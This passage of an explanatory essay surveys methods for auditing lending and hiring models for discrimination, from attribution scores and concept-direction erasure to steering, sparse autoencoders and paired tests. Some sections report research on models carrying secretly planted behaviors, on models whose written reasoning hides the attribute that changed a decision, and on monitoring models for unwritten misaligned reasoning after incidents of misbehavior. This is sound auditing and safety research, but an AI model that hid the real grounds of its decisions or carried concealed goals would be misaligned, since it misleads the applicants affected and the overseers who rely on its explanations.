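| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reference group's average is 0.5 in each case, so any complete method must give income a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C. The score depends on how the models treat people who earn far more than she does, so it doesn't show how a small raise would affect her.

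Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of two success rates. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to some feature. *Sensitivity* is the chance that she correctly flags a model that is, and *specificity* is the chance that she correctly clears one that isn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that the class allows. The theorem states that

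specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin without looking at the model gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while flagging everything gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than these. It doesn't mean that the scores are random or mislead on every real model.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. They used attribution scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine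 only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on the tables. One of them was LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Their remedy is to define the question exactly and query the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels containing a watermark affect an X-ray model. She calls the model sensitive if changing those pixels by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, she can detect over 90 percent of sensitive models with about 20,000 runs, and she will never flag an insensitive one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method can't search a whole image for unknown problems. For a lender, the simplest version is a paired test, which changes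 one attribute and compares the decisions.

### Signals nobody knows to look for

The watermark test works because the auditor already suspects the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the auditor does not know what signal to look for. They planted misleading signals in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attribution, would reveal this. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

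A discriminatory pattern in bank data is hard to notice, more like a blur in an image than a watermark. A reviewer who knows that a parish donation might matter can look up its attribution score, or delete it and rerun the model, but wouldn't think to check for a pattern that no one has noticed.

### A framework for fair explanations

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, treat the explanations themselves as something to audit. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but its explanations penalize one more heavily for debt and reward the other more for income. A comparison of approval rates would find nothing wrong. Their general condition for fairness is

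P(E | x_rel, A = a) = P(E | x_rel, A = b)

where E is the explanation, x_rel is the applicant's values for the relevant features, and A is the protected attribute, with a and b as two of its values. Among people who are alike in every relevant way, the explanations should follow the same pattern in each group.

The survey describes three ways a system can violate this condition. A network may represent a group differently because the training data contained few of its members. The attribution method may approximate the model less accurately for people unlike most people in the data. Or the explanation may be accurate but harder for one group to act on, for example if it amounts to telling people to earn $15,000 more.

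Popoola and Sheppard propose an audit in six steps:

1. Compare outcomes between groups.
2. Compare explanations between groups.
3. Change the protected attribute and see whether the explanation changes.
4. Compare how much it would cost people in each group to obtain a better decision.
5. Repeat the explanation and cost tests on later data.
6. Ask people from the affected groups whether they understand the explanations.

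This covers much more than a table of SHAP scores, but the framework defines the relevant features as everything except the protected attribute *and its proxies*, so someone has to identify the proxies first. In the segregated city, if the auditor calls ZIP code a proxy, the model fails the condition, because ZIP code scores +0.5 for everyone of one race and −0.5 for everyone of the other. If she calls it relevant, the model cannot fail, because no two people with the same ZIP code differ in race. Step 3 would also find nothing if she changed race but left the ZIP code alone. The framework therefore depends on the same judgment that made input review difficult, and a model trained on raw transactions has no list of named features to apply that judgment to.

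Popoola and Sheppard also warn that people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. They conclude that no method that examines only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its reasoning is fair. But they only sketch a proof, and they describe an important earlier result inconsistently, once as a proof of impossibility and once as a set of specific constructions. Even without the general claim, the possibility of concealment makes a lender's clean explanation weak evidence that its model is fair.

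### Where attribution helps

Attribution works best when the inputs are few, named and only weakly correlated. When features are independent, the two versions of SHAP give the same scores. Chen and colleagues describe a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages zero. For an applicant with a value of 1 on all three, both versions give scores of 1, 2 and 3. The impossibility theorem also does not apply to linear models. Even Kumar and colleagues, who are among the method's sharper critics, accept its use in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning.

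Boosted trees with a few dozen named features come closer to meeting those conditions than a network that reads raw transactions. A reviewer of the tree model can use attribution scores to shortlist features, then test each one for association with a protected group and change it to see whether the decisions change. Errors in the scores matter less when the scores only determine which features she checks first.

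A similar approach might help with raw data. Because the scores add up, an auditor could label each payment by category and total the scores for religious organizations or medical clinics across thousands of customers. If the total were large, the auditor would have good reason to delete those payments from the input and run the model again. But a small total would prove little, because positive and negative scores can cancel out, and the network may have picked up the same information from payments in other categories.

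## Searching inside the model for race and gender

Attribution methods score a model's inputs. Other methods search its learned representation for the part that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as gender. If these methods worked completely, a reviewer could list the model's features by name after training, replacing the list that engineers used to write beforehand.

### Directions that stand for a concept

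Suppose a bank wants to know whether a network like nuFormer distinguishes churchgoers from other customers. It takes a few thousand accounts and makes two copies of each, one with a $40 payment to a parish every Sunday and one with the same payment to a bookshop. The bank runs both sets through the network and subtracts one average representation from the other:

d = (average with the parish) − (average with the bookshop)

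Comparing two sets of examples that differ only in one attribute cancels out most of what they have in common and leaves a *concept direction*, a direction in the model's representation along which that attribute varies. A bank can look for a churchgoing direction without knowing any customer's religion, but it first has to think of churchgoing as something to look for.

In 2018, Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and others introduced *concept activation vectors*, which use a classifier to find the direction instead. A researcher collects examples of a concept and other examples, then trains a linear classifier to tell their representations apart. The vector is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The researcher then moves each representation slightly in that direction and reports how often the model's output rises.

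This second step can distinguish models that a probe alone cannot. In the earlier two-number example, the direction from group B to group A is (1, −1). If the final layer adds the two numbers, a small step along that direction leaves the output unchanged, because the first number rises by as much as the second falls. If the final layer uses only the first number, the output rises. But the test covers only small steps, so a model that responds to group membership only beyond some threshold could pass it.

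### Moving a representation to the midpoint

A researcher who has found a direction can also remove it. Suppose a language model screens résumés and represents each one with only two numbers. Résumés with women's names average (9, 12), and the same résumés with men's names average (3, 4). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so dividing by the length gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

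A résumé's position along this direction, h · u, is its first number times 0.6 plus its second times 0.8. The women's average is at 15 and the men's at 5, so the midpoint, b, is 10. The edit moves every résumé to the midpoint and leaves the rest of its representation alone:

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

Anna and Adam submit the same résumé under their own names:

| | Original | Moved to the midpoint | Moved to zero |
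|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (13, 9) | (10, 5) | (4, −3) |
| Adam | (7, 1) | (10, 5) | (4, −3) |

Anna's position is 13 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 15, which is 5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Adam's position is 5, which is 5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (3, 4). Later layers then receive identical numbers for both, so they cannot treat Anna and Adam differently.

Moving both résumés to zero would also make them identical. But it would shift Anna's three times as far, to a point unlike any real résumé, and later layers might then produce nonsense.

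The simple form of erasure described for the X-ray models subtracts each group's average, so it requires knowing every patient's group. The midpoint edit requires labeled examples only to find the direction. An employer could then apply the edit to candidates without knowing their sex or race.

### Résumé screening with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this edit on large language models (LLMs) that screen job candidates. They gave the models real résumés for information-technology jobs, in pairs that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, and compared how often the models recommended each version for an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over all four.

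The instructions worked when the prompt contained little else, as earlier studies had found. Then Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

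In Mistral Small 24B, whose weights anyone can download, the race gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the prompt included Meta's culture page and allowed only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed those gaps, but adding the top-10-percent instruction brought them back. The explanations never mentioned race or gender.

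Meta's page includes a passage about wanting many different voices, which might have influenced the models. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity, gaps of a similar size remained. Pages from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Names are easy to remove, so the researchers also tested a subtler clue. They anonymized the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white college in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The downloadable models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, so an employer that deleted every name would still have had a race gap.

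A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race was involved is that the college gap also shrank when they moved the résumés to the midpoint of a race direction. They had computed that direction from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios that signaled race mostly through names. The edit therefore suggests what the model inferred from the college, while an input review would have shown only that the résumé listed one. The label "race" may still be too narrow, because a direction computed from names will include anything else the model associates with those names, such as income or neighborhood.

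### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every token of the prompt. They also divided the difference between the group averages by how much each number normally varies, which reduced the damage to some models. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. They mention that an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to erase race from two smaller models removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

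These results are better evidence that a model uses race or gender than most of the X-ray experiments. Kim and colleagues retrained their classifier after each erasure, but Karvonen and Marks left the rest of each model unchanged. If moving candidates to the midpoint closes the gap, the original model was probably relying on information along that direction.

The edit had side effects, which varied a lot between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

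| Model | MMLU score before and after | Interview rate before and after, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The Gemma-3 models were the most fragile. In early trials, moving their representations to zero instead of to the midpoint left them unable to give valid answers.

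Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to removing bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if this model had started with race and gender gaps of 12 points each, raising everyone to the rate of the most favored group would have added only about 12 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

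The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. An outside auditor could not repeat the edit on GPT-4o or Claude, because the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers.

### Equal mortgage decisions from unequal representations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, found a model that made equal decisions although its representations differed by race. Their paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans.

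Gemma-3 12B had to answer A to approve an application or B to deny it. It approved 27.27 percent of applications with white-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one, so an auditor who looked only at decisions would have passed the model. Its confidence in its answers didn't differ by race either.

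Tripathy and Buckmann then measured the average difference between the paired representations at each of the model's 48 layers, using the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The length of the difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race while suppressing its effect on the decision, with the final layer acting as a last safeguard.

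Part of this pattern may simply reflect changes in the overall size of the model's representations. The difference was about 1 percent of the size of a typical representation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so much of the growth could come from representations in general getting larger. The sudden drop might also be a change of scale, since language models usually rescale their representations just before producing an answer.

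### Reversing decisions by steering

Whether or not the model amplifies the difference, it might still be able to affect a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by *steering*, which means adding a concept direction to a model's representation to see whether its output changes:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the average representation with a Black-associated name minus the average with a white-associated name. Setting α to 1 would shift a typical applicant's representation as much as changing the name does. Tripathy and Buckmann used values of α from 5 to 40.

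In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with white-associated names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of those approvals into denials. Doing the same in early or late layers had little effect. When Tripathy and Buckmann instead steered applicants with Black-associated names toward the white average, few denials became approvals.

They repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers. Steering did not reliably reverse decisions in Llama-3.1 8B. At the layers where that model was sensitive to steering, it gave the answers A and B a combined probability of less than half, so it was no longer following the instructions.

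In another experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from layer 46 of Gemma-3, a late layer, and added ten times that difference at layer 24. This reversed all 32 approvals, which they take as evidence that the late layers still contain information relevant to the decision. But the layer-46 difference is much longer than the layer-24 difference, so adding ten times the layer-46 difference may be a larger change than adding 40 times the layer-24 one.

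### Whether the signal matters in ordinary use

These experiments show that a signal related to race *can* change the model's decisions, but not that it does so for real applicants. At layer 24, the natural difference is about 1 percent of the size of the representation, so 40 times that difference is about 40 percent, which is more than any change of name would produce.

An invented model shows why the distance matters. Suppose a name can change some internal signal by at most 1, and the model adds points to an applicant's risk score only when the signal exceeds 10:

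extra risk = max(0, signal − 10)

The extra risk is zero for every real applicant. If a researcher raises the signal to 40, she adds 30 points of risk and the model denies one application after another. That connection exists in the model, but no application would ever activate it. The paired test changes the signal only by an amount that occurs naturally, and it changed 22 decisions out of 1,500, almost evenly in both directions.

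Tripathy and Buckmann ran placebo tests that answer part of this objection. They computed differences among white-associated names and among Black-associated names. These differences were much shorter, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals. This suggests that two arbitrary lists of names would not have produced the original result, and that the model represents something that varies more between the racial groups than within them.

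The placebo tests are less helpful for judging whether the *direction* of the push matters. The placebo differences were shorter, so multiplying them by the same α gave a weaker push, and the study does not mention scaling them to the same length. A stricter control would add random vectors of the same length as the race difference. If those also turned approvals into denials, the cause would be the size of the disturbance. However, pushes of the same length toward the white average did much less, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

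The hidden difference may also affect decisions when the prompt is more detailed. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also gave nearly equal results with simple prompts, but developed gaps when the prompt included a careers page. The mortgage prompt was just as simple, with six facts about the applicant and a one-line task, so equal decisions there are weak evidence of how the model would behave if the prompt included a bank's full lending policy.

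Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such differences does not systematically change outcomes. If the added difference is 40 times the natural one, a model could fail that requirement even if it has never treated a real applicant unfairly. The midpoint edit is a fairer test because it moves a typical applicant by only half the natural difference. A regulator could apply it to prompts as detailed as those a lender uses and count how many decisions change.

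### Sparse autoencoders

Every method so far requires the reviewer to name the attribute first. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each can be named. Leaving out a constant, it approximates a representation h as

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. There may be thousands of features, but for any one input nearly all the z values are zero. Training adjusts the directions so that the few active features reproduce h as closely as possible.

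People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a bank trained a sparse autoencoder on nuFormer, a reviewer might find a feature that was strongest for accounts with no Saturday payments and recognize the Jewish Sabbath without having suspected it beforehand, which no attribution method would make possible.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, tried the technique on a language model small enough to study in full. They trained it on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. Each layer represents text with 896 numbers, which the autoencoders converted into up to 4,480 features, with only 50 active at a time. They then ran 665 short prompts, such as "The girl", and recorded which features responded to 11 themes, including marriage, class and each gender.

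Of the 523 features selective enough to keep, 74 matched the theme "male" better than any other theme, but the match was usually loose. A feature that ranked every prompt about men above all other prompts would have an average precision of 1, and these 74 averaged 0.31. The model made no decisions about people, so the experiment couldn't show whether such features lead to unequal treatment.

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race features in the mortgage model using autoencoders that Google had released for Gemma-3, with about 16,000 features. At each of four layers, they ranked the features by how much their strength differed between Black-associated and white-associated names, after adjusting for credit score, income and the other loan details. None of the top features had a meaning related to race.

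They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders may have had too few features to separate it out. The information may also have been lost, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the representation and a difference of 1 percent could disappear in the error. A reviewer who read the named features would have found no sign of race, although subtracting one group's average from the other's had revealed a consistent difference.

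Karvonen and Marks had slightly more success in an exploratory analysis. They traced the models' yes-or-no answers back to sparse features and found that models in which more race and gender features affected the answer tended to show larger gaps when later given realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results, so they drew no firm conclusion.

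### Where sparse features have helped

Sparse features have been more useful when researchers already had labeled examples of the attribute. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to remove gender from the representations of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They wanted a search of celebrity photographs to return men and women in the same proportions as the whole collection. The table gives the average departure from those proportions, where zero is a perfect match:

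| Method | Departure from the collection's gender mix |
|---|---|
| No removal | 0.114 |
| Switching off gender features | 0.260 |
| Select-and-project | 0.079 |
| Gender direction from text, no autoencoder | 0.071 |

The usual method with a sparse autoencoder is to switch off the features that predict gender and rebuild the representation from the rest. On average this made the imbalance worse, though results varied widely. Bărbălau and colleagues propose *select-and-project*, which picks the features that differ most between photographs of men and women, combines them into a single direction and removes that direction from the original representation.

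Stronger removal did more damage to the model's other abilities. One version cut the imbalance to 0.035, but the AUC for recognizing hair color in the group it performed worst on fell from 0.755 to 0.629. The version in the table kept that AUC at 0.752.

Select-and-project uses its sparse features to build a single concept direction. A direction computed from text descriptions, without an autoencoder, did about as well. But adding the sparse features to BendVLM, a method that adjusts the search text, lowered the imbalance from 0.019 to 0.010.

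Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used sparse features to find what is unusual about a model. Their atlas is a set of 65,536 sparse features trained on four language models together, so that each feature means the same thing in all four. To audit a fifth model, they fit a linear formula that reconstructs its representations from the atlas features, and trained a second sparse autoencoder on whatever the formula could not reproduce. An auditor can concentrate on the features this second autoencoder learns, since the atlas features don't account for them.

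They tested this by secretly training models to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the feature for the planted behavior ranked first. On one of the two models they audited, the best matching feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with one trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six features reduced the share of relevant answers showing the planted behavior from 100 percent to zero, and unrelated answers remained free of it.

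Wu and Che also found a group of features in Qwen2.5 that they had not planted. These features, about emergency powers and public order, were distinctive compared with the four models in the atlas. Suppressing them reduced how often Qwen2.5 emphasized law and order in its answers on social issues, from 100 to 42 percent of answers.

Discrimination would be harder to find this way. The planted behaviors were conspicuous, and Wu and Che ranked features by comparing answers that showed the behavior with answers that did not. A race gap of a few points is not visible in any single answer, which would make that comparison difficult. The method also treats whatever the reference models share as normal. When a gap appeared in the models Karvonen and Marks tested, it always favored Black and female candidates. If an auditor built an atlas from models with that tendency, the tendency would not stand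 out in the next model examined.

### From complete explanations to narrower tools

Some researchers now doubt that a second network is needed to find nameable features. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of the neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B each have one main function. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis and attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

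Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that extra training had added to a model. If most neurons do have one recognizable function, reviewers could read a network's own features. Reviewers would still have to find out which combinations of neurons act as a proxy for race, since even a readable scorecard can contain a complex proxy.

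Another approach is to translate the model's internal numbers into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for doing this with the company's Claude models, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders is itself hard to read. Claude is a language model, and the numbers inside a network trained on card payments may be harder to translate.

The largest research teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team had for years mainly tried to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these work together to produce behavior. But on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities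 update* that the team now favors work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate misbehavior by its models, including attacks on real computer systems. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for unwritten misaligned reasoning and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. A bank could use tools built for this work to investigate a race gap it had already measured, but they would not give its reviewers a complete list of what the model had learned about its customers.

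## Testing decisions by changing the inputs

An auditor who can run a model may be able to detect discrimination without knowing what the model has learned. She can give it two applications that differ in one respect and compare the decisions. This test uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on both a scorecard with 16 features and a neural network with billions of weights.

### Questioning a model instead of a person

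Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, accept that reading an algorithm's code will not reveal what it will do, because someone has to run it. They still expect discrimination to be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. If a rejected applicant asked a hiring manager whether he would have hired her if she were a man, he might lie or might not know. An auditor can change the entry for sex in a model's input and run the application again.

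Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, the model that scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the procedure that builds the screener from past data. People decide what the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination in the screener originates in choices like these. For example, a data-entry firm could define a good worker as someone who enters a lot of data or someone who spends long hours at the desk. The second definition could put women at a disadvantage if they do more of the childcare. An auditor with the firm's records could train a model on each definition and compare how many women each model would select.

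The auditor could also repeat the firm's training. If her model predicts much better from the same data, the firm may have built a poor model deliberately. She could also run the training procedure on artificial records in which Black workers are more productive than white ones. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, something in the training procedure needs explaining.

Testing decisions this way requires firms to keep their training data and every component of the model, and to hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Search engines and advertising systems retrain so often that companies may not store enough to reconstruct the model behind a particular decision. The law could require them to, just as Congress made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market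 after the 2008 financial crisis.

End-to-end learning weakens part of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. They assume that people choose and construct the candidate inputs, so an auditor can question each choice. When one input is a column of payment descriptions, questioning that choice reveals much less. They also call it trivial to ask what would have happened if some characteristic of an applicant had been different. That is true when the characteristic has its own column in a table, but bank records have no column for religion, so to test its effect the auditor has to decide which payments to rewrite.

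### Comparing similar borrowers

Gillis proposes that regulators test a lender's pricing before any customer gets a loan. The lender builds its model however it likes. The regulator then applies the model to a set of hypothetical borrowers and records the interest rate each would pay. It decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination, without considering which inputs the lender used. The regulator can keep the set of borrowers secret so that lenders cannot tune their models to it. Gillis and Spiess add that testing in advance makes it easier to compare lenders, since they can all set prices for the same borrowers.

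Gillis suggests asking whether similarly situated borrowers pay the same, and whether the model widens or narrows the gap between groups relative to some baseline. The answers can conflict. Suppose a lender replaces a scorecard with a neural network, and the regulator gets these invented results:

| Average interest rate | Old scorecard | New network |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers | 6.0% | 5.6% |
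| Black borrowers | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Overall gap | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap between borrowers with the same income, debt and payment record | 0 points | 0.2 points |

The network narrows the overall gap and lowers everyone's average rate, but it charges Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same finances. If the CFPB's 2026 rule survives, the difference between borrowers with the same finances will matter most in US credit law. Gillis regards comparing similar borrowers as the second-best way to find out whether a lender used race, when no one can check directly.

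The result depends on how the regulator defines similar borrowers. The gap of 0.2 points might disappear if the regulator also matched borrowers on how regularly their salaries arrive. If it matched them on every payment, almost no two borrowers would be similar. Someone therefore has to decide which differences justify a higher price, much as someone has to decide which variables are fundamentals in the input accountability test. A regulator testing nuFormer would also need hypothetical borrowers with complete, realistic payment histories, which are much harder to invent than an income and a debt-to-income ratio.

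### The paired test and McNemar's statistic

A *paired test* avoids the matching problem by using the same application twice, with one attribute changed. Suppose an auditor takes 2,500 loan applications and makes two versions of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The model decides on all 5,000:

| | Man's version approved | Man's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version approved** | 1,200 | 150 |
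| **Woman's version rejected** | 90 | 1,060 |

The name made no difference in 2,260 of the 2,500 pairs. The model approved only the woman's version in 150 pairs and only the man's in 90, so it approved 60 more women than men, a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

Some decisions would flip even if the model ignored names, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. But those flips should go each way about equally often, like coin tosses. McNemar's test checks whether they do. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, its statistic is

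(b − c)² / (b + c) = (150 − 90)² / (150 + 90) = 3,600 / 240 = 15

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests and a value of 15 or more in about one test in 9,000, so the auditor can be confident that the name affects decisions.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If she had compared 2,500 women with 2,500 different men and found the same gap in approval rates, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, because the men and women would also differ in income, debt and other ways.

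The statistic measures only a consistent preference for one group. In the Bank of England's mortgage experiment, where 12 decisions favored one group and 10 the other, it is only 0.18. But it would also be close to zero for a model that favored women applying for car loans and men applying for business loans, if the flips canceled out. The auditor has to test each kind of loan separately to detect these opposite preferences.

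### Having a language model propose the attributes

Someone also has to choose the attribute to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. They tested seven language models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models had to decide which of 1,336 job candidates to interview, which of 2,500 synthetic loan applications to approve and which of 1,500 synthetic university applications to accept.

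The procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader, such as religion. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third removes attributes whose rewrites also change other things.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning, and McNemar's test shows whether the attribute made a significant difference.
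4. A further language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. If more than 30 percent of those cases cite the attribute as a reason, the procedure excludes it.

Testing many attributes can produce false alarms. If 100 attributes had no effect, a 5 percent cutoff would still flag about five of them. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the cutoff by the number of attributes, which here would lower it to 0.05 percent. The invented effect of names, which chance would produce about 0.01 percent of the time, would still be flagged.

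Some tests exclude attributes that the model cites in its reasoning, because they are designed to find influences that someone reading that reasoning would miss. An auditor looking for discrimination should include the cited attributes too, since a model that openly rejects people for their religion is still discriminating.

The procedure found 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minority groups. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness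 in the other. The procedure excluded religion for the other six models because their reasoning mentioned it too often.

Earlier studies had not tested some of the effects by hand. QwQ-32B selected candidates 4 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job did not require it. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored loan applications in flawless English, which could disadvantage immigrants. The Gemma models also favored a formal tone. Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for a vacation loan from an applicant with an income of $197,930, calling the purpose a significant red flag, but approved the same request in formal language.

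These models learned to use formal tone from raw text, although no one had listed it as an input. The paired test identified it and measured its effect, much as a scorecard lists each input with its weight. The test did better than most methods for searching inside a model have, and it required no access to the model's internal numbers.

### How reliable the procedure is

To check whether the procedure could find a known bias, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favor or penalize applicants based on a particular attribute. The procedure detected 34 of 40 such biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the language model used to read the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial terms as mentions of the attribute.

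A single run that finds no effect is weaker evidence than one that finds an effect. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the procedure found a gender effect every time and effects of formal tone and English proficiency four times, but an effect of ethnicity only twice. The test can also miss small effects. Assuming that a fifth of decisions flip, a test with 1,600 pairs and a significance cutoff of 0.1 percent has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 4.6 percentage points or larger.

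The published margins of error make some of the findings look less certain than they probably are. For a third of the 52 effects, the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, although every one of them passed a much stricter significance test. This is probably because the method used for the intervals treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, which loses the precision gained by pairing them.

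### Why written reasoning can't replace a list of features

Unlike a list of hand-designed features, a language model's explanation of its decision may not show reviewers every input that affected it. In one example, two loan applications described a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and possible fraud. It approved the one that described him as African American, citing his strong income.

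Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one of them. A janitor who reports that income may well warrant further review. The reviewer can see the influence of ethnicity only by comparing the two decisions. Across all the pairs where changing the ethnicity changed the decision, the model's explanations cited ethnicity only 1.7 percent of the time. Unlike a scorecard's table of points, which is the calculation that produces the score, a model's written reasoning is another output and can omit something that changed the decision.

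A model can also mention things that had no effect on its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, it sometimes described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Of 30 attributes that influenced other models without being cited, 17 had no significant effect on Grok. A reviewer who counted mentions of race would have ranked Grok as the most suspect model, though it mainly just said more than the others.

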